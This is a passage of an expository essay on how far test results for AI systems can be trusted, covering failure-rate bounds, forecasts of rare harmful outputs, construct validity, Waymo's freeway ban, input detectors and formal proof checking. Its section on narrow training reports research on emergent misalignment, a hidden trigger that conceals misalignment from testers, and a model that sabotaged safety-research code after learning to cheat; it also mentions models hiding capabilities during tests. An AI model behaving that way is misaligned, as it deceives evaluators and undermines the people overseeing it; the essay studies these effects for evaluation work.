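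Related prompts make the shortfall worse. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Published results often omit the information needed to make this correction. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate of harm per response, which matters to users because they receive individual responses, is therefore unknown.

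On the second condition, Kaur compared the text of two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is limited evidence because the queries came mostly from ordinary users, while a benchmark of attacks should resemble attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts.

A mismatch between test requests and deployment requests can easily matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at 0.3%, but 5% of deployment requests are of a kind the tests left out. If the model fails on all of those, its overall failure rate could be as high as about 5.3%. A million more tests of the old kind would barely change that figure.

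Better testing methods can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose an expert attack succeeds on 90% of models that have a dangerous capability and 10% of models that don't. If the attack fails, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence with p at 0.1%. But if the attack also succeeds on 85% of models without the capability, its failure reduces the odds by only a third.

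These success rates are illustrative. To measure the first one, testers need a model that they know has the capability, just as Li and colleagues needed known faults to test their checks. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. (If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, even a measured success rate will be too optimistic. A later section covers this.)

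### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test can also show how close a model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in ten thousand will probably cause no failure in testing, but measuring that probability still gives some information about the risk from a larger number of queries.

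The quantity they forecast is Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. It approximates the highest probability among n queries. They convert each probability p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score higher than ψ. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

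log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line until S equals 1/n.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same fraction, which is two thirds in the example below. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the others are forecasts.

| Number of queries | log₁₀ of Q(n) | Q(n) |
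|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

No query in the test had more than about a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, but in a deployment of a million queries, the worst query would probably cause a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been very large.

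In most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one particular sentence, because a single pass through the model gives that sentence's exact probability. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a key word anywhere in them. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

These forecasts all assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only the effect of increasing the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model.

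### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In an example chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about a sixtieth of the true value (1.8 orders of magnitude too low), even though the second set was only eight times as large.

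They identify two assumptions that can fail: that the line stays straight beyond the tested scores, and that the test includes the rare kinds of query that cause the worst failures. To study the second, they built a game in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. When the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the milder prompts. The cyclone networks failed for a similar reason.

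Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that the highest scores in a small sample predict those in a larger one. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The training also requires many examples of the kinds of input the model will receive in deployment, including the rare ones.

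In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the elicitation probabilities themselves. Sampling thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computing, so they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. A harmful reply that was 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counted as a hundredth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

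Their forecasts for unseen queries were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They took 309 harmful requests with 25 rewordings of each, then used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to make the forecast and the other 70% to check it. Rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both groups, as happens with neighbouring points in random cross-validation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for new kinds of request.

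In their other results, rewording a request without any attempt to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from about one in a million to 19%. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 requests once, with its most likely reply, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74%. Testing each request once, in one wording, can therefore miss most of the harmful behavior.

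### Conformal methods for language models

Testers can apply conformal prediction to text if they can mark each answer as right or wrong. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a version in which the developer splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the developer takes, say, 100 questions for which people have checked every claim. For each question, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims, then sorts these values and uses the 91st smallest. If a new question is exchangeable with the 100, everything left in its answer will be true with a probability of at least 90%. A bad model may have to delete nearly everything it wrote. (An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success.)

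As with surrogates, the 90% is only an average, so a medical chatbot could meet it and still be wrong about every rare illness. A guarantee for one answer also doesn't cover a whole task. If an agent needs 20 correct answers in a row and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time.

The guarantee can also fail when conditions change, and the remedy depends on what changed. If only the mix of questions changes, the developer may be able to correct for that by reweighting, as in the wing example. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may make the model sound equally confident about true and false claims. Reweighting can't fix that, because the relation between confidence and truth has changed. A new search tool that returns outdated pages could have the same effect. The developer would have to calibrate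 again with the new prompt or tool.

Long conversations also have the problem that Chin found in chains of surrogates, because each answer depends on earlier ones, including any mistakes in them. Calibrating on single questions would not reveal how those mistakes build up.

### Is there a distribution of conversations?

Exchangeability, the zero-failure bound and the forecasts of rare behaviour all require future inputs to be draws from some probability distribution. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, question whether this makes sense for open-ended conversations. Anyone can define a probability measure over all possible texts, but that is no reason to think future conversations will follow it.

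What users type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the work they are doing. Past conversations don't reveal the process that will produce the next ones, so a tester has to say which population or process a test represents and why it suits the intended use. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that if nobody can justify that link, "benchmark averages lack a defensible interpretation as guarantees".

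Developers could reply that they have records of many real conversations. A random sample of last month's traffic represents a real population, and if use changes slowly, it is probably a good guide to next month's. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will be representative in this way for many kinds of risk. This seems reasonable for an established product with stable uses.

A statistical guarantee based on records of past use is less convincing for a new model. If the new model can complete a day's programming work on its own, people will give it tasks they never gave its predecessor, so the old records lack the uses that most need testing. Attackers also look for whatever the tests missed. By contrast, a wing's shape and speed don't depend on how well the surrogate predicted the last wing, unless an optimiser is choosing the designs.

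Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution. In other cases, they recommend testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims, with explicit limits on the tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions covered.

### Correcting test results with data from deployment

A developer with some data from deployment can try to correct the test results. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address the case where people have rated test conversations, but the conversations or the raters differ from those in deployment. Their method also needs a sample of cases from deployment, but nobody has to rate them. The estimated average rating in deployment is

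average of μ(x) over deployment cases + average of w(x)(y − μ(x)) over test cases.

Here y is a person's rating of case x, and μ(x) is a prediction of that rating, based partly on an AI judge. The weight w(x) is larger for cases that are more common in deployment than in the test. (It also allows for raters who drop out before finishing.)

Suppose 80% of the test conversations are simple, with a failure rate of 2%, and 20% are complex, with a failure rate of 12%. The average failure rate on the test is 4%. In deployment, half the conversations are complex, so the true rate is 7%. If the predictor gives 2% for simple conversations but only 8% for complex ones, its average over the deployment cases is 5%. On the complex test cases, its predictions are 4 points too low on average. Those cases have a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the correction adds 0.2 × 2.5 × 4 = 2 points, which brings the estimate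 to the true rate of 7%.

The estimate would also be right if the weights were wrong but the predictor was accurate, because there would be no prediction error to correct. This is why statisticians call such methods doubly robust. If the predictor was wrong and every weight was wrongly set to 1, the estimate here would be 5.8%.

Guerdan and colleagues compared methods by how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true value, averaged over many degrees of mismatch between test and deployment.

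| Method | Synthetic data | PRISM conversations | DICES conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, which adds AI ratings but assumes no mismatch | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The improvement is large, but the researchers created the mismatches themselves, and the PRISM test used ratings from GPT-5 in place of human ones. These experiments have not yet shown that the method predicts how a released product will perform.

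The doubly robust estimator corrects for a different mix of cases in the test and in deployment, as the reweighting of calibration wings does. It assumes that the same person would give the same kind of conversation the same rating in both settings, so it can't detect that a model behaves worse in deployment on cases that look the same. Its purpose differs from that of the discrepancy term, which engineers add to cover the gap between a simulator and reality.

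To find out whether a test result holds in deployment, a developer has to check what happened in real use. Suppose people review 500 randomly chosen conversations from deployment and find failures in 9% of them, while the corrected test result was 7%. The 2-point difference is a rough estimate of the gap between testing and deployment, but the standard error of the 9% is 1.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With more reviews, the developer could estimate the gap separately for each kind of conversation, as Kulkarni and colleagues did for pressures at different points on their wing.

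Such a correction, like theirs, would be reliable only where someone has made measurements. It would also help least with the rarest harms, because a review of 500 conversations would probably find none of them, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

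## Can a general AI system be given a stated use and a domain of validity?

A reviewer who counts the failures in 500 conversations must first decide what counts as a failure. This is easy for a wing surrogate that predicts drag, because drag has units, the simulator supplies a reference value, and a wind tunnel can show whether the simulator is wrong. The properties people most want to know about in a general AI system, such as honesty or harmlessness, have no units and no reference value. Testers therefore must define what they are measuring before they can ask under what conditions the result holds.

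### What a score measures

If testers measure honesty as the share of factual questions a model answers correctly, they will mark down a model that repeats a common myth from its training data, even though it isn't being dishonest. They will also miss a model that gives false answers only when it is rewarded for them, unless the test offers such a reward. A test that measures harmlessness by counting refusals has a similar problem, because a model that refuses everything gets full marks.

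Social scientists call this the problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. Testers can check a model's factual accuracy from its output alone. They need experiments with people to find out whether people believe its false statements, and studies of the wider systems around the model to find out how far those statements spread.

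Two kinds of evidence support a claim of construct validity. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). If two honesty tests correlate at 0.7 across many models, that is some evidence that they measure honesty. But if both also correlate at 0.7 with a trivia quiz, they may only be measuring how capable the models are.

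Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for these patterns in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions. The questions covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The usual tool is a latent factor model,

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's 19 scores and f is a shorter list of capabilities that nobody observes directly. The matrix L gives the "loading" of each test on each capability, and e is the error peculiar to each test. Kearns used five capabilities. Tests of one capability should load strongly on the same factor, and other tests should not.

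In the standard version, a single factor explained 72% of the tests' shared variance, and 15 of the 19 tests loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor. An earlier study had called a similar factor "artificial general ability". Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for the number of parameters in the model. Similarly, reading and running scores would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because the older children would do better at both.

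Kearns then let size influence the capabilities directly and scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Three main factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning and causes, and keeping track of something over many steps.

This is weaker evidence about size than it appears. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped version without size and got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Removing the part of each score predicted by size lowered the average correlation between tests only from 0.64 to 0.48.

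Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on a new test. For each of the 19 sets of questions, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted their relation to the hidden set using the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The new method's advantage over the existing one was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single set. Both methods did far better than model size alone, so scores on some tests help to predict scores on others.

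All 19 sets come from one benchmark and use one format, and Kearns notes that none of them measures safety or alignment. Even this much evidence would be an advance for honesty and harmlessness, and it may come in time. Weidinger and colleagues point out that early thermometers gave conflicting readings, and that calibrating them led to a better understanding of temperature. But thermometer makers had melting ice and boiling water as fixed points. The nearest equivalent for honesty is probably a model that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive.

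### Whether rankings transfer

Testers can also check whether a score predicts results elsewhere, without settling what the score means. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging agent benchmarks by *predictive validity*, the correlation between agents' rankings on the benchmark and their rankings on tasks outside it.

Patel and colleagues' main evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on a public test and on a hidden one. In the planning track, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69, across 20 teams. In the execution track it was −0.13, across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues call the execution result "suggestive only". They also cite Bandel and colleagues, who compared rankings on six different agent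 benchmarks and found correlations from 0.32 to 0.85.

A low correlation can come from noise as well as from a failure to transfer. If a share r₁ of the variance in one test's scores reflects real differences between agents, and a share r₂ in the other's, the highest correlation to expect is

√(r₁ r₂).

If both shares are 0.7, two tests of exactly the same ability would have a correlation of about 0.7, which is what the planning track showed. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, so noise and ties may well explain much of the shortfall. The execution result is harder to explain by noise and ties, but 13 teams are too few to settle it.

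Rankings also leave out how well the agents perform. People mainly need the order to choose between agents, but they need the scores to decide whether any agent is good enough. In the planning track, hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average than public ones.

Patel and colleagues propose three tests of increasing difficulty. The first holds out random tasks. The second ranks agents on five types of task and checks the ranking on a sixth, for example moving from chillers to hydraulic pumps. The third rewrites tasks without changing the underlying problem, for instance by renaming a machine or adding irrelevant details. They have not yet run the full study. Their plan resembles the experiments in which Sharpe and colleagues held out families of shapes and Sun and colleagues held out cyclones. Here, however, the testers can hold tasks out of the benchmark but not out of the model's original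 training data.

### A learned system with a written domain

A driverless car is an intermediate case. Like a language model, it meets situations that nobody listed in advance, but it also has a written operational design domain, the conditions under which its developer says it should work.

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company found that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's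 *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) shows that the reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. It later offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In May 2026, after incidents at construction zones, California restricted the service and Waymo paused it nationwide. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed the service from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

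Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and added a freeway restriction to the company's permit. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

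The crash record and the ban don't contradict each other. Crash statistics leave out incidents without a collision, and even a high crash rate in a rare condition would barely raise the overall rate. Suppose construction closures account for one in every 10,000 miles driven, and the cars have injury crashes there at 100 times their usual rate. Their overall rate would rise by about 1%.

The written domain didn't prevent the failures either, because the cars were on roads where the company allowed them to drive. "Freeway" was too coarse a category because it included closures, which appear and move from day to day and require the car to ignore the usual lanes. But once the problem was known, the regulator could remove one type of road from the domain. A car can identify a freeway in advance and take another route, so Waymo could keep providing more than half a million rides a week on city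 streets.

MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from the miles that earlier versions drove. Developers replace language models even more often, and they can't restrict a model's use by anything as simple as road type.

### Why text is hard to bound

An engineer can describe a flight by its Mach number, angle of attack and a few other values, and a car company can list road types, speeds and weather. Text has no such agreed list. Testers can record a request's language, length and topic, but two requests that match on all three may carry very different risks. For example, a question about the safe dose of a medicine might come from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a relative.

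The distance and density rules for surrogates need coordinates, and a language model provides some. It converts each input into lists of numbers, often thousands of them, and testers can measure distances between these lists. But training arranges the numbers in whatever way helps the model predict text, so two inputs that are close together need not be equally safe. Changing "milligrams" to "grams" might move a question about a dose very little. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without changing its meaning can greatly change the risk.

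Conversations can also drift outside any limits set at the start. A developer might limit an assistant to tax questions and check every opening message. By the tenth message the conversation may be about the user's divorce, partly because of what the assistant asked. An agent also reads web pages and files that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Weidinger and colleagues mention harms that develop over long relationships with a chatbot and that no single message would reveal. They report that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and the system interact.

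### What detectors can find

Detectors can still recognise many unusual inputs. In 2023 Jie Ren and colleagues at Google tested detectors on models for summarising and translating text. A natural candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text. It turned out to be a poor guide to whether an input was unfamiliar. A version of the Mahalanobis distance worked much better:

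score(z) = D²(z; task data) − D²(z; general text),

where z is the model's internal representation of the input. Subtracting the distance from general text removes the ways in which any text might be odd, and leaves those that distinguish it from the task's own data. To decide which outputs to trust, Ren and colleagues did best by combining this distance with perplexity, since a model can do badly on a familiar input and well on an unfamiliar one.

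In the same year, Rheeya Uppaal and colleagues found that distances in a pretrained language model flagged text from a different domain almost perfectly. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas used perplexity to catch attacks that end in a string of machine-generated gibberish. Their method misses attacks people write in fluent prose, because that text looks ordinary.

These successes depend on a clear idea of what input is normal. A model that summarises news is trained on a narrow set of texts, so a chat transcript stands out. A general model is trained on a large part of the public internet, so few topics are new to it, and many of its failures occur on requests that resemble its training data.

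Most of a detector's warnings can also be false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of requests are unusual, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 95 unusual ones and 495 ordinary ones, so only about 16% of its warnings are correct. An engineer using a surrogate could run all 590 flagged inputs through the original simulator. There is usually no slower, more accurate version of a language model for the developer to use, so the developer has to refuse the flagged requests or pass them to a person.

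Developers have had more success with detectors that look for a particular danger than with detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on classifiers trained to recognise requests and answers about dangerous weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points. This approach is closer to the freeway restriction because it excludes a hazard that someone has identified, but it gives no protection against hazards that nobody has identified.

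### Narrow training with broad effects

A domain of validity also applies to only one version of a model. Engineers who retrain a surrogate on new wings can rerun their old tests to see whether its other predictions have changed. Developers retrain language models constantly, often for one task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that such retraining can drastically change behaviour unrelated to the task, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

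Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or suggesting dangerous activities to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

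Comparison models helped to locate the cause. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned, so training on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and this model showed almost no misalignment. The effect apparently depended on the intention implied by the code as well as the code itself. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them, so a red-team test that only counted compliance would have missed much of the change.

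Two further experiments concern what tests can detect. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a tester who didn't know the marker would have found almost no misalignment. They also trained models to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666. These models gave misaligned answers mainly when a question had a format similar to the training examples.

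Later work in 2025 found the effect in more realistic settings. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. One tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it remained misaligned in some agent tasks.

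These experiments show that a developer can't assume a model's behaviour is unchanged outside the task it was trained on. If a company retrains a model to write code and then tests only its code, it could miss a change in how the model gives medical advice. The experiments don't show that all narrow training affects behaviour on other tasks. Training on insecure code had no such effect when the user in the training examples had a good reason to ask for it, and most developers don't set out to train on harmful examples.

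Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found an internal feature, associated with morally questionable characters, that controlled much of this misalignment. Retraining on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. If one internal change affects many kinds of behaviour, a small set of varied questions may be enough to reveal it, as Betley's eight questions did. The exception is the model with the hidden marker, where the questions would also have to include the marker.

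### Narrowing the claim

One response to these difficulties is to make claims only about a stated deployment. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, also ties validation to an intended use, so testers must know the use, the context and the needs of the organisation involved. On that view, a hospital could validate a system that uses a general model to draft discharge letters, but nobody could validate the model itself without a stated use.

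*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a claim should include. The paper responds to a common misuse of data on driverless cars. California required companies to report how often a human driver had to take over during testing, and readers used these reports to rank the companies, though each company had chosen its own routes and conditions. Raw incident counts mislead in a similar way, because a chatbot with ten times as many users will produce more incidents at the same failure rate.

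Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which states the assumptions behind a comparison before anyone interprets the data. The table applies their headings to Waymo's crash claim and the imaginary hospital system.

| The contract states | Waymo's crash comparison | Discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Injury-causing crashes | Wrong or missing medication |
| Exposure | Miles without a human driver | Letters written |
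| Domain | Cities and roads served | Adult wards, in English |
| Data capture | Crash reports and mileage records | Doctors' corrections and a random sample of letters |
| Comparison and access | Human drivers in similar places; Waymo holds the mileage data | Letters by junior doctors; the hospital holds the records |

The hospital could measure every entry in the last column. It could also match the amount of testing to the risk, as FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development recommends. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws a similar lesson from gene editing and nanotechnology, where experts found it hard to set risk limits in general and easier once they knew the application.

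Each use needs its own evidence, which can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. If a developer needed a test of that size for each of 100 uses, the total would be $3.8 million and two million hours, and the results would apply only to those model versions. A large AI company could afford this, but a hospital probably could not. NIST's outline also notes that the people with the necessary knowledge work in different places. The developer understands the model but may not know how customers use it, and the customers don't understand the model.

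A stated use also doesn't stop people from using the system for something else. Doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, and people use work chatbots for personal advice. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only patient records as input and letting doctors edit every letter. A company that sells open access to a model has no comparable control. If it publishes careful evidence for 20 uses, its customers still have no evidence for any other use.

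### Seeking evidence for general use

The other response is to accept that people will use these systems for almost anything, and to look for evidence that holds across uses. Kearns defends this aim by arguing that users care whether the system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark. Patel and colleagues propose testing whether rankings transfer to new kinds of task, which would be one source of such evidence.

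Monitoring after release would be another approach, and medicine relies on it heavily. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of adverse events after vaccination, which helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines. The authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for the most affected group, males aged 12 to 17. Such a rare effect in one group would have been hard to detect in trials before release.

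This approach gives up some assurance because monitoring finds a harm only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for a wrong tax answer but not for help with a biological weapon. Microsoft's case studies found that strict testing before release, as in aviation and nuclear energy, gives strong assurance but takes a lot of resources and adapts slowly. Fields where conditions keep changing, such as cybersecurity and banking, use tests more to learn about risks than to approve a product. Nobody has yet said how much transfer between tasks, or how many months without a serious incident, would justify a claim about general use.

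The public evidence is also thin. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases. Monitoring data are even harder to check, because the operator usually holds them and has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data. They also warn that operators who don't record exposure and failures from the start may be unable to reconstruct them later.

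## What could take the place of physics checks for general AI systems?

A physics check can expose a bad prediction in conditions nobody has simulated, because the engineer knows an equation that the right answer must satisfy. Most of what a language model writes has no such equation. Some of its outputs must obey rules that a computer can check, but how much a pass proves varies widely. It proves the most for formal proofs, less for programs with tests, and the least for answers that testers can only compare with each other.

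### Proofs that a computer can check

In a formal proof, every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. There are too many steps to check by hand, so mathematicians use software such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each step regardless of who wrote it.

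On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

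1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers accept the proof.

None of these grounds depends on trusting Claude. If the checkers work, a false proof could not have passed, even if it came from an error-prone or deceptive model. The checks didn't require people to understand the proof either. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports machine checks that finished on November 21 with no errors. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, dated a day later, still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.

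Formal checking also avoids the problem of untested conditions. A checked proof is as certain in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics as in a familiar one, because the kernel checks the proof itself instead of predicting its quality from past outputs. But each of Claude's proofs needs its own check.

Proof checkers don't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept a correct disproof of it, even though that disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

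In practice, the mismatch can be harder to see. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. The formal statement for another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, over a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

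In engineering terms, the kernel does the verification. Deciding whether the statement captures what people wanted to know is closer to validation and still needs human judgement.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the main independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the "disproof" exploited a different bug in each. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report, and the other checker's bug already had a fix.

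Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which has been formally proved never to accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. The compiler used to build it could still contain a bug, so there is also a version in another programming language, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The communities used both versions on the Riemann proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

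The main limit on this method is that few of the things people ask of a language model have a formal statement. A hospital could state formally that a prescribed dose must not exceed a maximum, but it has no formal statement of what makes a discharge letter clear and complete.

### Programs that pass their tests

Computer programs are easier to check than letters because engineers can run them. Engineers already have good tests for some kinds of programs, such as those that use the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and approximately solves the equations of mechanics on them.

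*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in December 2025, tests whether language models can write 33 finite element and similar programs at the level of a first graduate course. It runs each program on prescribed inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference program. In five attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 tasks at least once and 26 every time. The models also had to write tests that accept the reference program and reject versions with known faults. GPT-5 did best at this, with an average success rate of 73.8%.

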